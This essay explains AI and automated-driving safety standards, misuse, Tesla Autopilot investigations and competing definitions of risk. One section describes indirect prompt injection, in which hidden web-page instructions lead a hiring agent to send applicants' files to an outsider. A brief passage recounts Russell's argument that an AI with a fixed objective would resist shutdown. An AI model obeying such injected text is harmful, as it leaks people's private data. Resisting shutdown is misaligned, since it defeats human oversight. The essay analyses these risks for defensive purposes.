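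Koopman had described the general problem five years earlier in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If dangerous surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with very many kinds that each occur very rarely, then a company may never make its vehicles acceptably safe by driving them and fixing failures as they occur. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots, which somebody who looked only at a sample of tickets would probably never see.

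Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous conditions and a car meets each of them once per 100 million miles on average. The car then meets one of them about every 10,000 miles. A company that tests the car for a million miles will meet about 100 of them, nearly all different. Even if its engineers fix every one, about 9,900 remain, and the rate falls by only 1%, from one every 10,000 miles to about one every 10,100.

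More testing lowers the rate very slowly. Halving it would take about 69 million miles, or 19 years for a test fleet that drives 10,000 miles a day.

Now suppose there are only 100 dangerous conditions, each occurring once per million miles. The starting rate is again one every 10,000 miles, but a million test miles would reveal about 63 of the conditions, and fixing those would cut the rate by 63%. The company can't distinguish the two cases by the initial rate, but it can by counting repeats. If it fixed nothing during the first million miles, about 37 of its 100 or so dangerous encounters would be repeats in the second case, but probably none or one in the first. If a test report lists 100 different problems and no repeats, many more problems probably remain, however quickly the engineers fixed those 100.

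The example assumes each fix removes only one condition. If the 10,000 conditions fall into 500 families of 20, and fixing one condition fixes its whole family, a million miles of testing would cut the rate by about 18%. Koopman (2018) allows for this and recommends using observed events to identify whole classes of unusual situations. The rule "Do not move until someone has located the pedestrian" is that kind of fix, because it would prevent many accidents that nobody has imagined.

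In a mailing list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update and every change to the roads may invalidate earlier driving experience. Miles driven with last year's software would then be weaker evidence about the safety of this year's.

It is still uncertain how heavy the tail is. In *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) also call the seemingly endless supply of rare dangerous situations a critical bottleneck, but they note that the problem lacked a rigorous definition.

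### Learning after release

ISO 21448 partly addresses this. Its method is iterative, a separate clause covers risk from scenarios that are still unknown, and manufacturers keep monitoring incidents after release. Manufacturers learn much faster from a large fleet than from a test programme. In the heavy-tailed example, a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year would meet about 6,300 of the 10,000 conditions in the first year.

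Even if the manufacturer fixed each condition immediately after it first appeared, there would still be 6,300 dangerous encounters on public roads. Most might end without injury, as most near misses do. Koopman and Widen object that the standard allows for later improvement but still rests on the presumption that the risk is reasonable on the day of release, which a heavy tail makes hard to support.

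UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases, allows for more uncertainty. A developer may expect the risk to be acceptable at release while admitting that this expectation could be wrong. The standard then requires safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case hold up in use, and feedback from the field to the engineers.

A robotaxi's safety case might claim that the software tracks every pedestrian near the car. The indicator could be the number of times the software loses track of a pedestrian who hasn't walked behind something. This would probably happen far more often than crashes do, and in thousands of different circumstances, so one indicator can provide evidence about many rare conditions before any of them injures someone. If Cruise had counted these failures, it might have noticed the weakness before October 2023.

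An indicator only covers claims somebody has made, though. If nobody had claimed that the car checks for people underneath before it moves, no measurement would have shown that it doesn't. For AI components, ISO/PAS 8800 takes an approach similar to that of UL 4600, with clauses on collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the argument that the system is safe.

### Is alignment a kind of safety?

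Cruise designed the pullover to reduce risk after a collision, so the car did serious harm while carrying out a well-meant instruction. Khlaaf makes a similar point about AI in general, and argues that AI researchers are wrong to treat value alignment as safety. The argument runs as follows:

1. Value alignment means designing AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values.
2. A system requirement is a statement of what a system must do to satisfy people's intentions or needs.
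3. Intentions and needs are subjective human values, so value alignment is a type of system requirement.
4. Safety means preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in an undesirable or harmful way. This includes harm from the intention itself, when the system does what people asked for, as well as harm from failed attempts to do it.
5. Evidence that a system meets its requirements therefore doesn't show that it is safe.

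Khlaaf concludes that alignment isn't enough for safety and shouldn't count as a subset of it. Even a system with well-meant specifications needs a risk assessment and additional oversight. Khlaaf also thinks that confusing alignment with safety lets developers neglect safety by showing only that a system does what they intended.

Khlaaf's argument supports the view that alignment isn't enough to make a system safe, which some alignment researchers had already accepted. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. Such an AI can still misunderstand the operator or make a disastrous mistake, and Christiano presented alignment as only one part of making AI go well. On this definition, Khlaaf's criticism applies to people who use "aligned" to mean "safe", but not to alignment research itself.

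Also in 2018, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind raised a more serious difficulty for step 3. They distinguished the "ideal specification", which is what people want, from the "design specification", which is what people give the system. Much alignment research is about the gap between the two. A cleaning robot that earns points for every piece of rubbish it collects might tip over the bin and collect everything again. An alignment researcher would call the robot misaligned because it meets its written requirement without doing what people want. Alignment in this sense is closer to checking whether the list of requirements is right than to adding another requirement. Engineers using ISO 21448 make this check when they look for insufficiencies of specification.

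Khlaaf could answer that even an ideal specification reflects what a particular party wants. A lender might want a chatbot to get as much money as possible out of people in debt, and the chatbot might understand this goal and pursue it legally. Some debtors might then skip meals to pay. Although the chatbot is aligned with the lender, a safety analysis should still list the harm to the debtors. Calling the chatbot misaligned with *human* values would avoid this problem, but somebody would then have to decide how much the debtors' interests count against the lender's.

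Khlaaf objects that measures of alignment are "subjective at best", but Khlaaf's own definition of safety also relies on a value judgement about which effects are "undesirable".

The claim that alignment isn't a subset of safety is weaker. A requirement can also be a safety requirement, such as "the car must not move until someone has located the pedestrian." For powerful systems, there is a further reason to count alignment as part of safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once off. If so, a safety engineer would have to treat a wrong objective as a source of harm in itself. A wrong objective could also defeat the oversight that Khlaaf recommends as an additional safeguard.

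### A published statement of intended behaviour

The argument is useful in practice when a developer writes down its intentions. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. The company announced a reorganised version in October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Assessors of general-purpose AI often lack a reference for judging whether a model has malfunctioned, and the Model Spec provides one. If a model does something the document rules out, its behaviour is unintended in much the same sense as in ISO 26262.

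An assessor would also have to ask whether a model that followed the document perfectly could still hurt someone. Suppose a developer's rules require a model to answer ordinary questions about diet frankly and without moralising. A teenager with an eating disorder asks for a very low-calorie meal plan and mentions a wrestling competition. If the conversation contains no sign of the illness, a model that provides the plan has followed the rules. In the terms of ISO 21448, the teenager's request is the triggering condition and the rule has an insufficiency of specification. If the conversation did contain signs and the model missed them, the problem is a performance insufficiency, and rewriting the rule wouldn't help.

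The Model Spec contains rules against causing harm, so some of its contents could be safety requirements in Khlaaf's terms, as well as statements of intent. Khlaaf would want to know whether each rule came from an analysis of who could get hurt, how badly and how often. Even a sensible list of desired behaviours doesn't show this, so an assessor would need the risk assessment behind the rules and would have to check whether it covers people like the teenager.

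## Intended purpose, misuse and attack

Screwdrivers are made for turning screws, but manufacturers know that many people also open paint tins with them. Product safety standards therefore distinguish the use a manufacturer intends from other uses it can foresee. The EU's AI Act makes this distinction in two definitions, which CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 borrows.

The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

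The committee added two notes to the second definition, explaining that human behaviour includes the behaviour of all relevant types of users and that misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The words about other AI systems are in the Act itself. They would cover a clinic's booking program if patients' AI assistants each reserved dozens of appointments and cancelled most of them at the last minute, even though no person had done anything unusual.

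### The provider writes the purpose

In prEN 18228, "performance" means a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and real-world testing means testing the system for that purpose in its intended context. The provider's description of that purpose therefore determines much of what testers measure.

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications and describes its purpose as helping recruiters decide which applications to read first. The company's testers check whether recruiters who read everything find the strong candidates sooner. An employer with 2,000 applications then reads only the top 50 and rejects the rest. If the company had described the purpose as choosing whom to interview, its testers would have had to find out which applicants the program ranks low and why.

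The draft limits this power through a separate clause on foreseeable misuse, and the overall remaining risk has to be acceptable under such misuse as well as for the intended purpose. Reading only the top of a long list is very predictable, so an auditor could expect to find it in the risk file, but the company can still leave it out of its performance figures.

The intended purpose also affects who has legal duties. The Act's list of high-risk uses mostly refers to what a system is intended for. If a company sells a text-sorting tool "not for recruitment" and an employer recruits with it anyway, Article 25 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, can make the employer the provider, with a provider's duties. That seems fair if the seller meant what it wrote. If the seller's advertisements showed a personnel manager sorting CVs, the definition of intended purpose helps the employer, because it also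 covers advertisements. But it doesn't settle which prevails when the advertisement and the manual conflict.

### Careless, disobedient and malicious users

ISO 21448 defines misuse as use in a way that the manufacturer or service provider didn't intend. It distinguishes two kinds by their effect.

Direct misuse can set off the hazardous behaviour. For example, a driver switches on a motorway function in a town, and the car drives past a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes hazardous behaviour harder to control or its results worse. A driver who has fallen asleep can't correct the car's steering errors, even though falling asleep didn't cause them, and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt will suffer worse injuries in a crash.

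The standard's definition of a functional insufficiency includes a system's inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, indirect misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. If a camera that should notice a sleeping driver doesn't, the engineers must deal with that weakness in the car even though the driver misused it.

The standard distinguishes misuse from deliberate abuse. The note under "misuse" leaves out deliberate alterations to the system and use intended to cause harm. The scope clause has a broader exclusion, for deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, or "feature abuse". A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a pair of hands probably belongs here. But a driver who picks up a phone has also acted deliberately and against clear instructions. A driver who switches the system on outside the operating conditions in the manual has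 usually done the same, yet the standard gives this as an example of misuse, not abuse. The exclusion must therefore cover less than its wording suggests.

A manufacturer that wants a short list of hazards could still use the wording to justify one. Koopman and Widen warn that companies mainly interested in compliance have a strong incentive to read definitions in whichever way costs them least.

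European product standards had guidance on misuse before the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC's *Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021) limits foreseeable misuse to lawful, predictable behaviour in good faith. Use in bad faith counts as abuse, which manufacturers generally needn't consider, except in areas such as security. The definition in prEN 18228 has no condition about lawfulness or good faith.

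| | Careless user | User who knowingly ignores the instructions | User who means harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | misuse | misuse or "feature abuse", depending on the reading | outside the scope |
| CEN and CENELEC guidance (2021) | foreseeable misuse | foreseeable misuse, if lawful and in good faith | abuse, generally outside the scope |
| prEN 18228 (May 2026) | misuse, if foreseeable | misuse, if foreseeable | misuse, if foreseeable |

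The last cell depends on a plain reading of the draft. "Intentional" might only mean that the user knowingly departs from the instructions. But a provider can easily predict that some people will ask its chatbot for malicious software, and the definition doesn't exclude them.

### Autopilot and the parked fire engines

Tesla's Autopilot controls the car's speed, keeps its distance from the car ahead, and steers within the lane. Tesla classes it as level 2, which means the driver has to supervise it constantly. In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating why cars with Autopilot engaged kept hitting emergency vehicles stopped at the scene of earlier accidents.

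NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyses sixteen such crashes, including some with road maintenance vehicles. Where available, video showed that the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. A car at 65 mph covers about 230 metres in that time. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the collision.

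The intended use required drivers to pay attention and supervise, so this looks like misuse. But the car's monitoring system checked for hands on the steering wheel, not attention, and by that measure most of the drivers were doing what Tesla required. All eleven had their hands on the wheel, and nine had received no alert until the last minute before the crash, if at all.

Under ISO 21448, published in the same month as NHTSA's analysis, the drivers' inattention was indirect misuse. The car had two weaknesses: it didn't respond properly to a stationary vehicle, and it didn't detect that the driver wasn't watching the road. An example in the standard describes almost this combination.

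NHTSA reached a similar view without using this vocabulary, writing that a driver's misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design makes the behaviour foreseeable.

The agency then widened its analysis to 956 crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

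- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had switched off the steering function by accident.

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators could determine how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the crashes, and that it was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those.

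NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' level 2 systems. When a driver steered slightly, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed automatically. This gave drivers a reason not to steer while Autopilot was on. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver isn't in control, while other manufacturers use words like "assist".

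The evidence shows that the same kind of avoidable crash happened many times and that the monitoring system didn't prevent it. That is enough for a safety engineer to add the misuse to the list of things to fix. The evidence can't show whether people crash more with Autopilot than without it, because Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report.

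### The recall and what followed

Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot on 12 December 2023. Its official subject, in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), is "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". This names a defect in the car, even though the word "misuse" could have put all the blame on drivers. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla didn't accept the agency's findings but agreed to add warnings. According to Teslarati, the software update also suspended drivers from using the steering function if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

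By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had the update, but drivers may still behave much as before. NHTSA opened a new inquiry (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024) after 20 further crashes in cars with the update. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. That part is a weak safeguard against misuse because the person misusing the car can turn it off.

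California focused on Tesla's marketing. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a decision that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had misled buyers. Tesla had also advertised a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla then dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state, which allowed it to keep its licence to sell cars there.

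The AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to other laws, but its definition of intended purpose would make that advertisement awkward for a manufacturer. If promotional statements help to define that purpose, a driver who took no action could claim to have used the car as intended.

In 2019, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida bent down to look for a dropped phone, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, one of whom died. An American jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

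While Tesla's appeal was pending, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups filed a brief opposing what they see as a new duty to fit non-standard safety features. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That is a reasonable point about punishment, but a risk file is meant to prevent the next crash, and finding one driver 67% responsible doesn't make the next driver less likely to drop a phone. Koopman and Widen would have the system itself guard against misuse, for example by refusing to engage on roads with cross-traffic if the manufacturer designed it for motorways.

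Tesla's more capable system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has raised similar questions. NHTSA has upgraded an investigation of how the system performs in poor visibility, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reports that the investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles.

Condon mainly discusses a crash in Texas, where a Tesla hit a house at high speed and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators concluded that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The earlier drivers did too little while the system drove, but this driver took control from it, so the crash provides little evidence about whether Tesla's software keeps drivers attentive.

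### Models without a single purpose

A chatbot can draft a wedding speech, explain a blood test and repair accounting software, so its provider can't easily write down one intended purpose. Under the European guidance of 2021, if a product comes without information from the manufacturer, its intended use is whatever people can generally expect. For a chatbot, that would be nearly anything people do with text, which is more than anyone could test.

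Khlaaf proposes giving such models an operational design domain (ODD), as self-driving cars have. Khlaaf argues that without one, the models have too many possible applications for anyone to feasibly evaluate their risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf would likewise require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

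The proposed description has five categories, each with subcategories: 17 areas of application, 8 kinds of people involved, 6 points where something can reach or affect the system, 19 protected characteristics such as age and disability, and 7 kinds of assets. Assessors consider each entry, even if it doesn't look like a risk, and then rate the hazards they find by probability and severity.

The lists give an idea of why Khlaaf wants to fix the application first. They allow 17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 combinations, or about 108,500, and choosing one application leaves about 6,400. An assessor can skim the many trivial ones among those, but no team could skim the combinations for every application at once.

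One objection is that users decide how a system is used. A car can check its position against a map, but a public chatbot can't verify whether the person asking about insulin doses is a nurse, a novelist or a worried parent. A developer could write "not for medical advice" in the terms of use and then classify millions of medical questions as misuse. Tesla's manual set similar limits, and in about a quarter of the 106 crashes that NHTSA examined most closely in 2022, the main factor seemed to be use in conditions that the manual warned about.

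The objection is much weaker for products built on a model for one job. A hospital that buys a tool for writing up consultations knows who logs in, what they do with it and which patients it affects. Khlaaf's proposal suits such organisations well and was partly meant for them, since many organisations that use AI take no part in developing it. The developer of an open chatbot, by contrast, can enforce only the limits that the software can recognise, such as restrictions on topic.

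For the most capable models, the EU's AI Act instead defines systemic risk by a model's high-impact capabilities, its reach, its effects on society, and whether damage can spread at scale through products that rely on it. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, developers assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They consider what the model can do, what it tends to do and which tools it has. A company that follows the code must therefore assess whether its model could help someone make a weapon, even if it sells the model only as a programming assistant.

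This stops the provider from narrowing the assessment by describing a narrow purpose, but only for a few developers and very large harms. If a chatbot occasionally gave a diabetic the wrong insulin dose, its developer could argue that the risk isn't systemic, and that the rules for high-risk systems don't apply either because it never intended the chatbot for medical use. The first argument gets weaker as the number of users grows, because reach is part of the definition of systemic risk, but there is no fixed number of users at which it fails.

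### Safety and security

Some people who use a system against its purpose are attackers, and engineers have traditionally dealt with attacks separately from safety. Khlaaf explains that safety means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, while security means preventing something in those surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. Security engineers protect the confidentiality of information, its integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and its availability to the people who need it.

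This difference affects which methods are suitable. Security teams often score vulnerabilities, which are weak points an attacker can exploit. Khlaaf considers this a poor way to identify how an AI system might hurt people when nobody is attacking it. Khlaaf also objects to how AI developers use the term "red teaming". In security, it means staging an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use it to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model, which Khlaaf considers closer to stress testing. A company that has only tested its model this way can report a red-teaming exercise without knowing whether it would detect an intruder.

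The vehicle standards take the same approach. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, and a table in its introduction assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles.

The same failure can be classed as a safety problem or an attack, depending on its cause. If dirt makes a 30 sign look like an 80 and a car speeds up, engineers using ISO 21448 would treat the dirt as a triggering condition. If a prankster gets the same result with black tape, the manufacturer could call it an attack and leave it to the security team, who might answer that nobody has broken into anything. The car behaves the same way in both cases, and checking the sign against a map would work for both.

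The European committee is drafting a separate security standard for AI, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The draft went to enquiry in May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. It covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with training data or designing inputs that make a model go wrong, and leaves the security of ordinary servers and networks to existing standards. It defines cybersecurity risk as a combination of the size and probability of potential loss or disruption to an AI system. According to its introduction, attacks can also harm people's health, safety or rights, but managing those harms belongs to the overall risk management process.

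### Instructions hidden in a web page

Suppose a recruitment firm uses an AI agent to read applicants' professional web pages. One page contains an instruction, invisible to human readers, to send all the other applicants' files to an outside address, and the agent follows it.

The security draft calls this "indirect prompt injection", meaning that an attacker places instructions in data that an AI system will later process. A provider following prEN 18282 therefore has to consider the attack when identifying threats, choosing countermeasures and planning tests. But the agent works as well after the leak as before, so the "loss or disruption" to it may look small. The notes mention harm to an organisation and the confidentiality of the system's assets, which might include the files, but they don't mention the applicants.

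prEN 18228 does cover the applicants, because it applies to risks to fundamental rights and the leak interferes with their privacy. It is less clear whether the provider should list the event as misuse. The person who planted the text never used the agent in the ordinary sense, although "interaction with other systems" could stretch to a web page. This matters little as long as the event appears somewhere in the risk file.

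On paper, prEN 18228 covers the risk and prEN 18282 covers the technical defence, with a clause linking its results to the system's other risk controls. A company is more likely than the standards to leave a gap between the two. Its security team might rate the attack as minor because the agent kept running, while its risk team leaves the attack out because it considers attacks the security team's job. An auditor can check for this by asking for the entry that names both the attack and the people it would hurt.

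The same failure can happen without an attacker, which makes it easier to miss. An applicant's page might include an old newsletter with the line "forward this to everyone on your list", and the agent might follow it. By definition this isn't prompt injection, because nobody meant to influence the agent. CEN-CENELEC's security draft also covers "model flaws", but defines them as weaknesses that somebody exploits. In both cases the agent can't tell an instruction from other text, but only the risk management draft clearly covers the case without an attacker.

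Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so this firm's provider has a reason to follow both drafts. An agent that books restaurants can have the same weakness and leak a customer's address book, but it probably isn't a high-risk system, and its provider needn't follow either draft.

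## The two meanings of risk

Apart from CEN-CENELEC's security draft, most standards for AI use one of two older meanings of "risk".

In product safety, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If two saws cause accidents equally often, the one that can cut off a finger carries more risk than the one that can only scratch it. In company management, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A saw maker's risks then include a lawsuit and a rise in steel prices, but also a competitor's bankruptcy, which would help the saw maker's sales. "Harm-based risk" and "organisational risk" are convenient names for these two meanings.

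| Document | What risk is | Whose losses count | Can it be positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) and IEC 61508 (2010) | probability of harm combined with its severity | people, owners of property, the environment | no |
| EU AI Act (2024) | probability of harm combined with its severity | people, through their health, safety and rights | no |
| ISO 31000 (2018) | effect of uncertainty on objectives | the organisation | yes |
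| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | effect of uncertainty | mainly the organisation | yes |

The AI Act defines risk in terms of harm but has no definition of harm, so JTC 21 had to supply one.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), takes its terms from ISO 31000. It states in its introduction that the purpose of risk management is "the creation and protection of value", whereas a safety engineer would put a guard on a saw to prevent injury. According to a note in the same document, international standards define risk in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion.

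ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and doesn't mention objectives in the definition. However, clause 6.1.2 requires a company to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". A risk that aids an objective makes no sense under the harm-based definition.

### Both definitions in one document

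ISO/IEC TR 5469 has two entries for "risk", each labelled with its field in angle brackets. Entry 3.3 is for functional safety and entry 3.4 is for organisations.

A note labels the organisational definition the "core definition" and the other discipline-specific. Under Clause 5.1, both are valid for AI, but the document does not use the "core" definition again.

The labels are necessary because the definitions aren't interchangeable. TR 5469 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. If "risk" here meant organisational risk, a chemical plant could count as safer after buying better insurance. The entry for safety prevents this reading by citing entry 3.3 by number.

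Even so, Clause 5.2 soon departs from the committee's definition of "risk". It claims that safety functions also reduce "the risk of having serious economic implications". A lost contract, for example, is neither an injury nor damage to property, so "risk" here just means "chance". The inconsistency is harmless, but it shows how hard it is to use a common word in only one sense, even just after defining it.

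### A hiring tool in two sets of books

In an invented example, a large retailer builds its own AI tool to screen 50,000 job applications a year. The tool has learned from past decisions to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, and it wrongly rejects 2% of applicants, or 1,000 people. Most of them are women who took time off to have children. The company's lawyers estimate a 1% chance of a claim that would cost €500,000. Repairing the tool would cost €200,000.

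The expected loss from the claim is 0.01 × €500,000, or €5,000, so the repair costs 40 times as much as the loss it would prevent. A manager who considers only these figures will not repair the tool. The repair would pay for itself within the year only if the chance of a claim were above 40%. Over five years, with the same chance each year, the expected loss is €25,000, and the tool will have wrongly rejected 5,000 people.

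Under the harm-based definition in prEN 18228, the record looks very different. Discrimination interferes with a fundamental right, so the company expects to harm 1,000 people a year. The cost of the repair comes to €200 for each person harmed in the first year. (If the tool rejected 1,000 people at random, an assessor would find it harder to say which right was involved.)

Once the company has measured the error rate, it knows roughly how many people the tool will wrongly reject. The main remaining uncertainty is the lawsuit. Read strictly, "effect of uncertainty" means that discrimination the company knows about and expects is hardly a risk at all, whereas under the harm-based definition, near-certainty makes the risk larger.

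The lawyers' 1% estimate also depends on what the applicants know. If the 1,000 people decided independently whether to sue, a 1% chance of any claim would give each person about a 1-in-100,000 chance of suing. Such a low chance is believable only because rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected. If a new law required the company to explain every rejection, and the chance of a claim rose to 50%, the expected loss would be €250,000 and the repair would be worth the money, even though the tool would be treating applicants exactly as before. Companies that rely on organisational risk alone are therefore most likely to overlook harm that the victims don't notice.

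In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris of the Alan Turing Institute recommends that companies assess both kinds of risk. One event can involve both, as when unlawful use of personal data violates people's privacy and brings the company legal costs and bad publicity. Considering the people affected can also improve the company's estimates of its own risk. A manager who knew about the 1,000 rejections would have good reason to ask the lawyers how they arrived at 1%.

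### Making rights an objective

The hiring example understates what ISO 31000 can cover, because organisational risk depends on an organisation's objectives, which needn't be financial. If the retailer adopted the objective that no applicant should suffer discrimination, the 1,000 rejections would count as a failure to meet it, regardless of the lawyers' view.

The notes in ISO/IEC 42001 mention health and safety and the environment alongside finance as possible subjects for objectives, and an informative annex suggests others, including fairness.

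A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 must also consider people outside the company. When it analyses its AI risks, it must assess the possible consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. Clause 6.1.4 separately requires a process for assessing how AI systems affect individuals, groups and societies, in their intended use and under foreseeable misuse. The company must then consider the results in its risk assessment.

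The reply's weakness is that the retailer sets its own objectives. It could adopt fairness as an objective in a good year and drop it in a bad one. A right doesn't depend on someone else's priorities, so an applicant has the same right not to suffer discrimination whether or not the retailer has made fairness an objective.

One clear advantage of organisational risk is that it can include what is lost by doing nothing. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI tool that would find tumours its doctors miss. A harm-based risk file lists the patients the tool could hurt, but not those who go undiagnosed if the hospital never buys it, because an unused tool causes no harm. A hospital that manages organisational risk can record the tool as an opportunity and compare it with the dangers. Under the harm-based definition, such benefits can matter only later, when somebody decides whether the risk is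 acceptable.

### What an auditor could insist on

Suppose an auditor checks the retailer's management system against ISO/IEC 42001. A note under clause 6.1.1 lets the organisation adopt a view of risk that suits its context, and lists Guide 51's harm-based definition as one option. The auditor therefore can't insist on the harm-based definition, or on the organisational one if the company has chosen Guide 51's.

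She can insist on an impact assessment. If nobody had looked at how the tool affects applicants, she would report a nonconformity. If the company had done an assessment but left out the employment gaps, she would still have a good case for reporting one, because the clause covers the tool's intended use, which includes rejecting applicants. It is less clear how thorough the assessment must be. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) covers this in detail, but it contains guidance, so an auditor can't hold a company to it.

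Getting the tool repaired is much harder. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and if they are purely financial, an expected loss of €5,000 will easily meet them. Clause 6.1.3 then requires "designated management" to approve the remaining risk, which takes only a signature. The company can therefore record both the 1,000 people and its decision to do nothing about them, and still pass.

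The auditor's best remaining argument would be a legal one. Clause 5.2 requires a company's AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, which presumably include discrimination law. She could ask how the company is keeping that commitment when its own assessment describes discrimination. But she isn't a judge, and the company could reply that no court has found against it.

In an audit against prEN 18228, by contrast, the risk file would have to include the discrimination, because the draft fixes the definition of risk. The file could leave out the lawsuit, because CEN-CENELEC excludes risks that organisations face from the draft's scope. An auditor therefore couldn't require the €5,000 estimate.

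Even here, she couldn't just order the repair, since the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk. But the criteria have to be objective and concern harm to people, so a low chance of being sued would be a poor criterion. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as is "technically feasible", a phrase that doesn't mention cost. The retailer has a price for the repair, which suggests that it is feasible.

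### NIST's framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This definition has the same structure as harm-based risk, but it uses "consequences" instead of "harm", and consequences can be positive, negative or both, as in ISO 31000.

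Leone de Castris classes NIST's definition of risk as organisational, which fits the framework's treatment of decisions better than its treatment of losses. NIST lists harm to people, organisations and ecosystems side by side, so the retailer could count both the 1,000 applicants and the €5,000 under the definition.

The retailer then largely decides for itself what to do about them. Under item Govern 1.3, an organisation decides how much risk management it needs based on its own risk tolerance. Under Govern 1.4, its policies and controls reflect its own risk priorities. The framework therefore lies between the two meanings, because it covers the losses a safety engineer would look for but lets the organisation decide how much they matter.

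NIST also has a crosswalk, a table that matches items in its framework with clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It pairs Govern 1.3 with the clauses on planning, risk assessment and risk treatment. The table helps readers find the related clauses, but a matched item and clause can still rely on different definitions of risk. A company that marks both as complete might never compare the definitions.

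### The European response

At first, Europe seemed likely to follow the international documents. In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2023) analysed the proposed Article 9 and expected the European standards to resemble ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's framework, because standards bodies usually aim for some compatibility. Schuett added that this was not guaranteed.

A Commission presentation from May 2024, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, contrasted the Act's definition of risk with "effect of uncertainty" and aligned it with Guide 51 and with other EU product laws. It also listed where ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 depart from the Act: they define risk differently, deal mostly with organisations instead of products, contain more guidance than requirements, and do not cover some of the Act's requirements.

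The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, made the same case later that year in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. It found that international work on AI standards mostly addresses risks to organisations' objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to people from AI systems. It argued that standards written for the Act should address the risks each product poses to people. It judged ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the Act's aims but thought some of its clauses worth reusing.

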